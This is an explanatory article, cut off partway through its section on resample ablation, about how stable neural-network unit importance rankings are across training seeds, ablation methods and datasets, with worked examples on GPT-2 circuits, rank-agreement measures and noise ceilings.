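# Stability of unit importance rankings across random seeds, ablation methods and datasets

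## Ranking the parts of a neural network by importance

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design how a network learns but not what it learns, which is why the field exists. A standard procedure is to disable the parts of a network one at a time, measure how much a chosen behaviour suffers, and sort the parts by the size of the effect to produce an importance ranking. Researchers use these rankings to decide which parts deserve closer study and which the network can do without. Both uses assume that repeating the measurement under slightly different conditions would give roughly the same order.

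### What there is to rank

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A final matrix then converts the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

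*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential description of what happens between a transformer's input and output. Each position in the text has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as the token's own vector. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. Removing a part of the network is therefore a well-defined operation, because the part's contribution is one term in the sum. An experimenter can replace that term and let the rest of the network run.

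Attention heads and neurons supply most of the terms added to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes weights over the tokens so far, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads within a layer run independently and in parallel, and their outputs add up. Neurons are in the other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

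A unit here is any part of a network that can be scored for importance, such as a neuron, a head, a whole layer, an edge (the connection that carries one part's output into a later part's input) or a learned feature (a direction in the network's activations that a second network has identified). The choice of unit determines the length of the ranking. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also counts the two weight matrices of each MLP as units, which brings the total to 168. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores edges, and the same model has 32,491 of them.

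### The importance score

To ablate a unit is to replace its output with a value that does not carry its information about the current input. Zero is the simplest such value, though researchers also use averages, values from other inputs and fitted constants. The importance score of a unit $u$ is the behaviour before ablation minus the behaviour after it, averaged over a dataset:

$$I(u) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[\,M(f, x) - M(f_{u \leftarrow a}, x)\,\big]$$

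Here $f$ is the trained network, $f_{u \leftarrow a}$ is the same network with the output of unit $u$ replaced by $a$, $D$ is the set of inputs, and $M$ is a number that measures the behaviour of interest. A large positive score means that the behaviour gets much worse without the unit. As a simple example, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that has sixteen attention heads and classifies sprays of particles from a collider. The paper sets each head's output to zero in turn and ranks the heads by how much the mean difference between two logits drops.

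Conventions differ on the sign of the score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so a helpful unit gets a negative score. This difference is harmless once noticed, but sorting by absolute value, as many do, matters more because it puts units that hurt the behaviour at the top of the list instead of the bottom.

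### Indirect object identification

Papers in this literature often use indirect object identification (IOI) as an example task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Conditional Co-Ablation* with the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

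The main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that act directly on the output by replacing each head's output with its value on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. They let the change reach the logits directly, but not through later heads. Only a few heads near the end of the network had a large effect. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) made the logit difference fall sharply. These heads put most of their attention on "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers.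 In a separate test of copying, a name fed to one of these heads was among its top five output tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 made the logit difference rise. These two heads also copy names, but with the opposite sign, so they rank last by signed score but near the top by absolute value.

### What the score depends on

The importance score of head 9.9 depends on the formula's four other arguments as well as on the head itself. The IOI task shows how each of them can affect the score.

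The first thing an importance ranking depends on is the trained network $f$. "Head 9.9" refers to a position in one particular set of weights. If GPT-2 small were retrained from different random starting weights, the architecture would not require the head in that position to do the same job.

Ablation also requires choosing the replacement value $a$. When Wang and colleagues removed heads altogether, they used each head's average output over sentences with three different names. An average over the IOI sentences themselves would have removed too little, because every IOI sentence repeats a name and the average would have kept the information that some name occurs twice.

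The dataset $D$ matters because the model's behaviour varies with the input. Adding a middle sentence that mentioned Mary a second time reduced the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. On such prompts, any head has a much smaller logit difference to account for.

Finally, a head's importance depends on the measure $M$. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally scores zero on the logit difference, but it would count as helpful if $M$ were the probability of "Mary", because it makes "Mary" more likely relative to other words in the vocabulary.

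Méloux and colleagues conclude that a unit's importance score, and therefore its rank, is a random variable rather than a fixed property of the unit. The effect of ablating a unit is an exact quantity for one input and one replacement. But researchers report the average of these effects over a finite sample, as an estimate of the average over all inputs of that kind.

### Circuits and faithfulness

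Ranking units is often a step towards finding a circuit, which is a small set of units that is supposed to carry out one task, usually given with the edges between them. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before, and others steer the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from that name. The name movers then write out the remaining name. The circuit also includes backup heads, which have a large effect on the output only when the name movers are removed.

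Zhang and colleagues rank units by score and define the circuit of size $K$ as the first $K$ units in the ranking. Hanna and colleagues got better circuits from a greedy search over scored edges than from taking a fixed number of top-scoring edges. With either method, errors in the scores carry over into the circuit.

The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness: ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. The replacement values often come from a corrupted input, a prompt matched to the original but changed so that the right answer differs or disappears. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. If $b$ is the full model's performance on the original prompts, $b'$ its performance on the corrupted ones and $m$ the performance of the circuit, they define faithfulness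 as

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

so that 1 means full recovery and 0 means that the circuit does no better than the corrupted model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison. Their 26 heads, with the other heads ablated and the MLPs left alone, came within 0.46 of the full logit difference of 3.56, or 87% of it. A high figure does not single out one circuit, however, and Hanna and colleagues note that many circuits may reach the same faithfulness. A faithful circuit is therefore weak evidence that the ranking behind it was the right one.

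### Estimating scores from gradients

Exact scores take a lot of compute because each unit needs its own run of the network. According to Méloux and colleagues, scoring an edge takes two forward passes per example. Scoring every edge of GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, on a dataset of 1,000 sentences would take about 65 million passes.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) presented it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, building on an earlier proposal by the researcher Neel Nanda. Take an edge from unit $u$ to a later unit $v$. Let $z_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original prompt $s$, let $z'_u$ be its output on the corrupted prompt, and let the loss $L$ be the behavioural measure with its sign flipped, so that a rise in $L$ is a drop in performance. The estimated effect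 of corrupting the edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes for a tiny nudge, and the formula multiplies that rate by the size of the actual change. This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass yield the estimate for every edge at once, and researchers then average over many pairs of prompts.

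The estimate would be exact if the loss changed linearly between the two activations, but often it does not. Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact ones on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and found a weak relation, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. On two tasks out of three, the top of EAP's list nevertheless matched circuits that people had found by hand better than an older automated search using real ablations did. The estimate is worst when the loss barely changes near the original activation but climbs steeply further on, because the gradient and the score are then near zero however much damage the full replacement does.

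Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at $m$ points on the way from the corrupted prompt $s'$ to the original, blending the two prompts' token vectors, and averages:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

Five points were enough in practice. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. For subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges.

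EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with exact scores on every task, and EAP's scores always correlated less. But over the full list of edges, EAP's ranking agreed better with the exact ranking than EAP-IG's did. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges. On IOI, circuits built from either estimate levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact scores passed 0.8. The choice of estimator can therefore change a ranking, as can the four arguments of the score itself.

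Most large comparisons still use estimates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses EAP-IG because a separate pass for each component takes too much computation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) lists several ways to improve the estimates, including second-order terms and substitutes for the raw gradient. The same paper cautions that small errors in the individual scores do not guarantee a faithful circuit when many units change together.

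### Early pruning results

Ranking by ablation became popular partly because an easier method, inspecting attention patterns, had disappointed researchers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that researchers first explained a model's output by where its heads directed their attention, until several studies found that drastically altering attention patterns could leave the prediction unchanged. Removing a head and measuring the result at least tests cause and effect.

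In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in a translation model's encoder, the half of the model that processes the source sentence. Only 8 removals changed translation quality significantly, and half of those improved it. When they removed heads together, they could delete about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of the heads in the language model BERT, before performance fell noticeably. They chose the order of deletion using a gradient-based score much like the ones above, which worked better for this purpose than the exact one-at-a-time scores.

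Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality. The last heads removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's subject. Their method kept training the encoder while it removed heads, so the remaining ones could adapt, and the result does not mean that the 38 heads did nothing in the original model.

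Even with that qualification, these results made rankings look very useful. If a few heads account for most of a model's performance, a researcher can study the top-ranked heads and ignore the rest.

### Three questions of stability

Whether it is safe to rely on a ranking depends on how much the order changes when the conditions change. A different behavioural measure captures a different behaviour, so some reordering is expected. Reordering across random seeds, ablation methods or datasets is more troubling, because people tend to quote rankings as if these choices did not matter.

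- Does the order hold in another training run, when the same architecture learns from a different random seed? *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) addresses this for attention heads.
- Does it hold under another ablation method, when the experimenter puts a different value in place of the unit's output?
- Does it hold on another dataset, whether a fresh sample of the same prompts or prompts of a different kind? Michel and colleagues already tried a second test set for each of their models, and the effects of removing a head on the two sets correlated at above 0.5.

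## What it means for two rankings to agree

Michel and colleagues found that the effects of removing individual heads correlated at above 0.5 between two test sets. That figure is hard to judge on its own, because a correlation of 0.5 can come from either noisy measurements of the same underlying ranking or accurate measurements of different rankings.

### The usual measures

Most comparisons use a rank correlation, which runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Spearman's $\rho$ depends on how far each unit moves. If unit $i$ out of $N$ shifts by $d_i$ places, and there are no ties,

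$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Because of the squaring, one long move costs more than several short ones. Kendall's $\tau$ uses pairs of units instead. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

A $\tau$ of 0.6 means that the two rankings put 80% of pairs in the same order. Both measures have the drawback of counting the bottom of the list as much as the top. In a ranking of 144 heads, 87% of the pairs contain no top-ten head, so $\tau$ mostly reflects the order of heads that researchers are unlikely to study.

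Top-$k$ overlap, the number of units that appear in both top-$k$ lists, avoids this. The Jaccard index divides the size of the overlap by the size of the union. For two lists of length $k$ that share $s$ units, it equals $s/(2k-s)$, so two top-ten lists that share five heads score 0.33 rather than 0.5. In their paper on statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable when the data are resampled. For lists of ten, that threshold allows one substitution.

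Overlap does not measure how far a unit fell. A drop from 10th to 11th place lowers top-10 overlap as much as a drop from 1st to last. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that gradient estimates on the IOI task recovered 95% of the 20 heads that mattered most under exact patching, but head 4.11 came 7th in the exact ranking and 27th in the estimated one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports rank-biased overlap alongside Spearman and Kendall. This measure averages the overlap at every depth of the list and gives the top the most weight, but the user must choose how quickly the weights shrink.

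The coefficient of variation measures how steady one unit's score is over many repeats. It is the standard deviation of the score divided by the absolute value of its mean, $\sigma/|\mu|$. It does not show whether the order holds, because even units with steady scores can change places if their scores are close. It also becomes very large when the mean is near zero, as it is for most units in most networks.

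### Ten heads scored twice

Suppose that two measurements of ten heads give these (invented) scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second | 1.90 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The top three heads keep their order and the other seven reverse. The top-three lists are identical, with a Jaccard index of 1, but the top-five lists share three heads, for an index of 0.43. The squared shifts in rank add up to 112, so Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.32. Of the 45 pairs, 24 keep their order and 21 reverse, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.07. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is above 0.99 because the three large scores dominate it. The coefficient of variation is 0.03 for head A and 0.75 for head D.

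Now suppose the second measurement had instead ordered the heads D, E, F, A, B, C, G, H, I, J. Spearman's $\rho$ would rise to 0.67 and Kendall's $\tau$ to 0.60, although the top three heads in the two rankings would now be completely different.

Knowing how concentrated the scores are helps in choosing $k$. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) computes a number of "effective heads", $(\sum s)^2 / \sum s^2$, where $s$ runs over the heads' scores. For non-negative scores, this equals the number of heads if all scores are equal, and 1 if a single head has all the importance. The first row of the table gives 3.1, so comparing the top three heads makes sense there, while comparing the top five mostly adds noise. The paper also compares the sets of heads that together account for half of the total importance, which removes the need to fix $k$ in advance.

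### The chance level

Some overlap happens by luck. If two top-$k$ lists are random draws from $N$ units, each unit on one list has a $k/N$ chance of being on the other, so on average they share

$$k \cdot \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

units. That is 0.69 heads for the top 10 of 144, and 1 neuron for the top 100 of 10,000. For the 144 heads, random lists share three or more only about 2% of the time, so an overlap of three is already evidence of something, even though its Jaccard index is just 0.18.

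The score expected by chance depends on the comparison. *Beyond Patching* (2026) compares rankings of GPT-2 small's heads with the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit. It scores each ranking by averaging the fraction of heads listed so far that belong to the circuit. A random ranking scores about 0.18 because 26 of the model's 144 heads are in the circuit.

Ties can raise overlap far above this baseline. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step of short proofs, and compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. They ranked heads by how many connections each had in the extracted circuit, and the top-ten lists from the two networks had an average Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads had equal counts, and the code broke ties by head number, so both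 lists could fill with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

They also extracted circuits repeatedly from a single network and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The Jaccard index was 0.78–0.80, about the suggested threshold for stability. At 75% sparsity, however, random selections of the same size scored 0.75–0.77, so a Jaccard index is hard to interpret without its baseline.

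### The noise ceiling

Measurement noise limits agreement from above. The reliability of a set of scores is the correlation between two independent repeats of the same measurement. If two sets of scores have reliabilities $r_x$ and $r_y$, and would correlate at $\rho_{\text{true}}$ without noise, then *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the observed correlation as

$$r_{\text{obs}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_x\, r_y}$$

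If the true agreement between two rankings is 0.9 and each measurement has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. This correlation is low mainly because the measurements are noisy, since even identical true rankings would have an expected correlation of only 0.5 at this reliability.

The usual way to estimate reliability is to split the examples in half, score every unit on each half and compute the correlation $r$ between the two sets of scores. Since each set uses only half the data, $r$ understates the reliability of the full measurement. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, corrects for this and turns a split-half value of 0.5 into 0.67.

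Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, ran this check on three language models. They removed the part of each attention head's output that points in the same direction as the head's own value vector for the current token, and measured the change in loss on two sets of 64 documents. The split-half reliability of the effects was 0.80 in GPT-2 small, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. The low reliability of the Pythia-160M scores would limit how closely they could agree with any other set of scores.

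Reliability is a property of the measurement rather than the network. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports a split-half Spearman correlation of 0.974, with only 100 examples per half, from zeroing whole heads of GPT-2 small on a task of repeating a short word sequence. Removing a whole head on a narrow task probably has much larger effects, relative to the noise, than removing one direction on general text.

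*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes a common error in using noise ceilings, which is to treat split-half reliability as the highest possible correlation when it bounds the share of variance that a model can explain. If only one side of a comparison is noisy and its reliability is 0.5, the highest expected correlation is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. Basavaraj and Kumar treat their noise-corrected correlations as rough diagnostics, because the reliabilities come from half the data and the correlations from all of it.

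Researchers also have to choose what to count as noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares networks' predictions with human ratings of images, and computes each network's reliability from ten independently trained copies. The resulting reliability ceiling counts differences between copies as noise, which is sensible when the aim is to predict human ratings. It would be a mistake in a study of whether rankings survive retraining, because those differences are what the study is meant to measure.

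Used properly, the formula can also rule out noise as the cause of a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* measures how irrelevant context changes eight models' answers to each question in a benchmark. On one benchmark, the corrected reliabilities were at least 0.75 but the correlations between models were near zero, so the models must differ in which questions the context affects.

### Why the top can hold while the rest shuffles

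Two units swap places when the noise is larger than the gap between them. If each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, two units whose true scores differ by $g$ come out in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the first row of the table as the true scores and let $\sigma$ be 0.05. Heads A and B are 0.5 apart, about seven standard deviations of the difference, and will practically never swap. Heads D and E are 0.01 apart and will swap 44% of the time. The noise is the same in both cases. Importance scores are often heavy-tailed, with a few units far above a crowd of near-equals, so a stable top and an unstable remainder are what one should expect.

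*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, October 2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers added random noise to a model's input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and then set the top-ranked neurons to zero one by one until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. In a 70-billion-parameter model with over a billion neurons by their count, zeroing three neurons was enough. The method found the same three from 16 different texts in five languages, including news, biographies and encyclopedia entries.

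This stability is impressive, but it covers only the top three places in a list of a billion. Qin and colleagues report no comparable figure for the neurons further down, and the result gives no reason to trust the order there. Even at the top, stability required long enough texts. In another 70-billion-parameter model, the number of critical neurons varied between 10 and 39 for texts shorter than ten tokens and settled at 7 for longer ones.

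### Four reasons for disagreement

The most familiar reason two rankings differ is sampling noise, since each is computed from a finite set of examples. More data reduces this kind of disagreement, and resampling the data (the bootstrap) estimates its size.

More data does not help when two scores measure different things. Changing the replacement value, dataset or behavioural measure changes what the score means, sometimes without anyone noticing. Huang audited an existing script that was supposed to zero one head at a time. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies them by a single matrix, which mixes them. The script zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's output in the layer. A paper would describe both this procedure and correct ablation as "zeroing a head", but their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.11 and no head in common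 in their top fives.

Rankings can also differ because they describe different networks, such as networks from two training runs, and each can be accurate for its own network. Comparing them requires a way to match units between the networks.

The last reason is that the question may have no unique answer, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these sub-networks as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per sub-network. They also took two candidate algorithms for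 XOR, searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

The XOR network was not an exception. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks and trained on far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

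Once the network, replacement value, dataset and measure are fixed, a unit's importance score is a single number, and with unlimited data two measurements of it must agree. But the question of which units carry out the task may not have a unique answer. If either of two heads could do a job alone, a search for the smallest circuit can keep either one, and no amount of data will settle which is correct. In their later paper, Méloux and colleagues distinguish this non-identifiability from instability. Circuits that change a lot under small perturbations are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since some of the change may come from small samples or crude estimates.

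An explanation arguably doesn't need to be unique. The XOR paper discusses the view that if an explanation predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other good explanations exist. This view works for someone who wants to steer a model, but less well for someone who wants to say that a particular head is *the* place where something happens.

### Which units matter and what they do together

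Two analyses can pick different units and still reproduce the same behaviour about equally well. Méloux and colleagues extracted circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for a task in which the model must predict a year later than the one in the prompt. Two settings of the same gradient method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.086, or three shared edges. Yet their error rates were nearly the same, with each circuit giving a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the inputs. Comparing only the edges would miss this similarity, although similar error rates do not show that the circuits compute the answer in the same way.

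Sheng and Fu describe a similar case in one pair of examples from their ordinary and sparse networks. Information followed the same broad route in both, from early reading components through a small selector to the output, but the specific components differed.

Rankings can agree on the importance of individual units without showing their joint effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to between 18.1 and 18.5, and zeroing any three left it below 25, but zeroing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. A ranking based on zeroing one neuron at a time could give these neurons the same modest scores on every repeat without reflecting the effect of zeroing all four.

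### What papers call a seed

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and papers use the word for several different sources of randomness. A result that "holds across five seeds" may refer to any of these:

- The training seed fixes a network's starting weights, the order of its training data, or both. Basavaraj and Kumar's eight training seeds fix both.
- A data seed determines which test examples a script generates or selects. The network stays the same.
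- A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features, has its own training seed. Changing it can change the list of units even though the model underneath has not changed.
- A control seed picks the random units that an experimenter ablates for comparison.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses 42 and 123 as labels for two training runs of a small model. Elsewhere, it uses 42 as the seed for a batch of test prompts and 123 as the seed for choosing control heads.

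Xu's results for Pythia 1B, a larger model in the same family as the two above, show that a single control seed can be very misleading. The task was to continue a repeated pair of random tokens, and the intact model got 4.05% right. As a control, Xu ablated randomly chosen heads in the same layers as the heads suspected of doing the task. With seed 123, accuracy rose to 36.05%, about nine times that of the intact model. Across eight more seeds, accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tried to trace the jump to particular heads but found no consistent mechanism. Xu recommends at least five control seeds whenever the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction.

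Even many draws may not give a stable estimate of the spread. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) finds that the effects of ablating random sets of neurons are heavy-tailed, because a few sets happen to include neurons the model depends on heavily. The measured spread keeps growing as more sets are drawn, so the paper compares its results with the mean effect of the random sets instead.

Huang used 1,000 control draws, which took almost no compute because each draw only averages five single-head effects that were already recorded. But Huang never removed the five control heads together, so this kind of control could not have revealed a joint effect like the one in Pythia 1B.

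## Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Every ablation described so far replaces a unit's output with some other value. In a transformer, no value is neutral, because later layers respond to whatever the residual stream contains. Researchers commonly choose one of four replacements. The choice can change how units rank even when the network, dataset and behavioural measure stay the same, and more data does not remove the difference.

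### Four replacement values

Let $z_u(x)$ be the output of unit $u$ on input $x$, and let $a$ be the replacement, as in the formula for the importance score.

| Method | Replacement $a$ | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Damage from removing everything the unit writes |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[z_u(x')]$ | Damage from losing the variation between inputs |
| Resample | $z_u(x')$ for a random other input $x'$ | Damage from supplying another input's value |
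| Optimal | $\arg\min_{c}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(f_{u \leftarrow c}(x), f(x)\big)$ | Damage that remains with the least harmful constant |

In the last row, $L$ measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's output. For language models it is usually the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They call all four methods total ablations, because the replacement carries no information about the current input. They call replacement with a value from a corrupted input a partial ablation, because the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the original. Mixing the replacement with the unit's original output gives a weaker version of any of these ablations.

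The difference between zero and mean ablation is easiest to see after splitting the unit's output into two parts, as Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, do:

$$z_u(x) = \mu_u + \delta_u(x)$$

Here $\mu_u$ is the unit's average output and $\delta_u(x)$ is its deviation from that average on input $x$. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation keeps the average but replaces the deviation with one from a different input.

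### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a network has two units, A and B, and its correct output is their sum. Unit A always outputs 10. Unit B outputs +3 or −3 with equal chance. The intact network makes no errors, so a unit's importance is the average squared error after ablating it.

| Method | Unit A | Unit B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 9 | A |
| Mean | 0 | 9 | B |
| Resample | 0 | 18 | B |
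| Optimal | 0 | 9 | B |

Zeroing A makes every output wrong by 10, and zeroing B makes every output wrong by 3. The mean of A is 10, so mean ablation leaves A unchanged. When B receives a resampled value, half the draws match the original and cause no error. The other half make the output wrong by 6, a squared error of 36, so the mean squared error is 18.

All of these scores are correct. The network needs the 10 that A supplies, but A carries no information about the input, so a constant could replace it. Whether A is the more important unit depends on whether "important" means that the network needs the unit's output or that the unit carries information about the input.

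The same pattern holds for any network that adds up its units' outputs. If a unit has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its squared-error score is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ under zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ under mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$ under resample ablation. Mean and resample ablation therefore always rank these units in the same order, but zero ablation can rank them differently because it adds the squared mean. Li and Janson show that the mean is also the optimal constant when the rest of the network is linear in the unit's output and the loss is squared error.

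These results change for a signed measure such as the logit difference. If the logit difference is linear in the unit's output, mean and resample ablation give the same average score, because the average effect of many replacements equals the effect of the average replacement. Apart from sampling noise, the two scores can therefore differ only because of nonlinear steps in the network. The effect of a constant output can also cancel across prompts. On IOI, a head that always pushes towards "Mary" raises the logit difference when "Mary" is the answer and lowers it when "Mary" is the wrong name. If both cases are equally common, zeroing this constant push does not change the average logit difference.

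### Zero ablation

Zero ablation needs no reference data. Zeroing a head's output has the same effect as deleting the head to make a model smaller, which is why zero ablation suited the early pruning studies.

Park and colleagues give another reason to use zero ablation. They studied models that write long solutions to mathematics problems, and their prompts varied so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that no average output seemed typical. They tested mean ablation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition. Mean-ablating either of two different groups of five heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. Because mean ablation barely distinguished the groups, they used zero ablation for the main experiments.

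The lack of a suitable average is a good reason to avoid mean ablation. The similar scores are a weaker reason, because the two groups may really have mattered about equally.

The main results also show that zero-ablation scores can be hard to interpret. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing a few heads that the researchers had identified on trivia questions reduced the score on all four mathematics and science benchmarks to 0. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads chosen in the same way lowered the AMC score only from 81.9 to 79.5 and raised the score on two sets of harder competition problems. The heads in the smaller model may be essential to almost everything it does, or the zeros themselves may have broken the model. Park and colleagues therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that a model needs the heads under complete removal.

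The usual objection to zero ablation is that heads essentially never output exactly zero during training, so later layers were not trained on such an input. Normalisation also complicates the measurement, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size just before computing the logits. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that removing components shrinks the stream, so the division inflates all the logits together. The raw logit of the correct token then reflects this inflation as well as the loss of the component. In GPT-2 the distortion is large enough to make the ratio of measured to predicted damage negative. Oskin avoids the problem by measuring the difference between the logits of the predicted token and its strongest competitor, which cancels any shift common to all logits.

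### Mean ablation

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a unit's output, so it usually disturbs the residual stream less than zero ablation does. But the mean may be a value that the unit never produces. In the worked example, B outputs only +3 or −3, and its mean is 0. A later layer that distinguishes sharply between those two values could respond unpredictably to 0.

The average also depends on which inputs go into it, so the choice of replacement partly determines which task is being studied. An average over IOI prompts keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation over this dataset will therefore find units that help choose between names, while zero ablation may also find units that make the model output a name at all.

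Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names for this reason, but the precaution seems to matter little for single units. Li and Janson found a mean damage per unit of 0.0405 when they averaged over IOI sentences and 0.0412 when they averaged over sentences whose names were all different. The precaution could still matter when researchers remove many heads at once, since the averages that replace those heads could all still carry the information that a name repeats.

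Mean ablation can also go wrong when the average is taken over very few prompts. Such an average is still close to particular prompts, and it can push the model towards particular wrong answers. Li and Janson calculate a separate average for each position in the prompt, but IOI prompts differ in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average would be that prompt's own value, so ablation would remove no information. They solve this by pooling the later positions.

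### Resample ablation

A resampled value is always one that the unit actually produces, but it carries information from another input, so the network may confidently give that input's answer.

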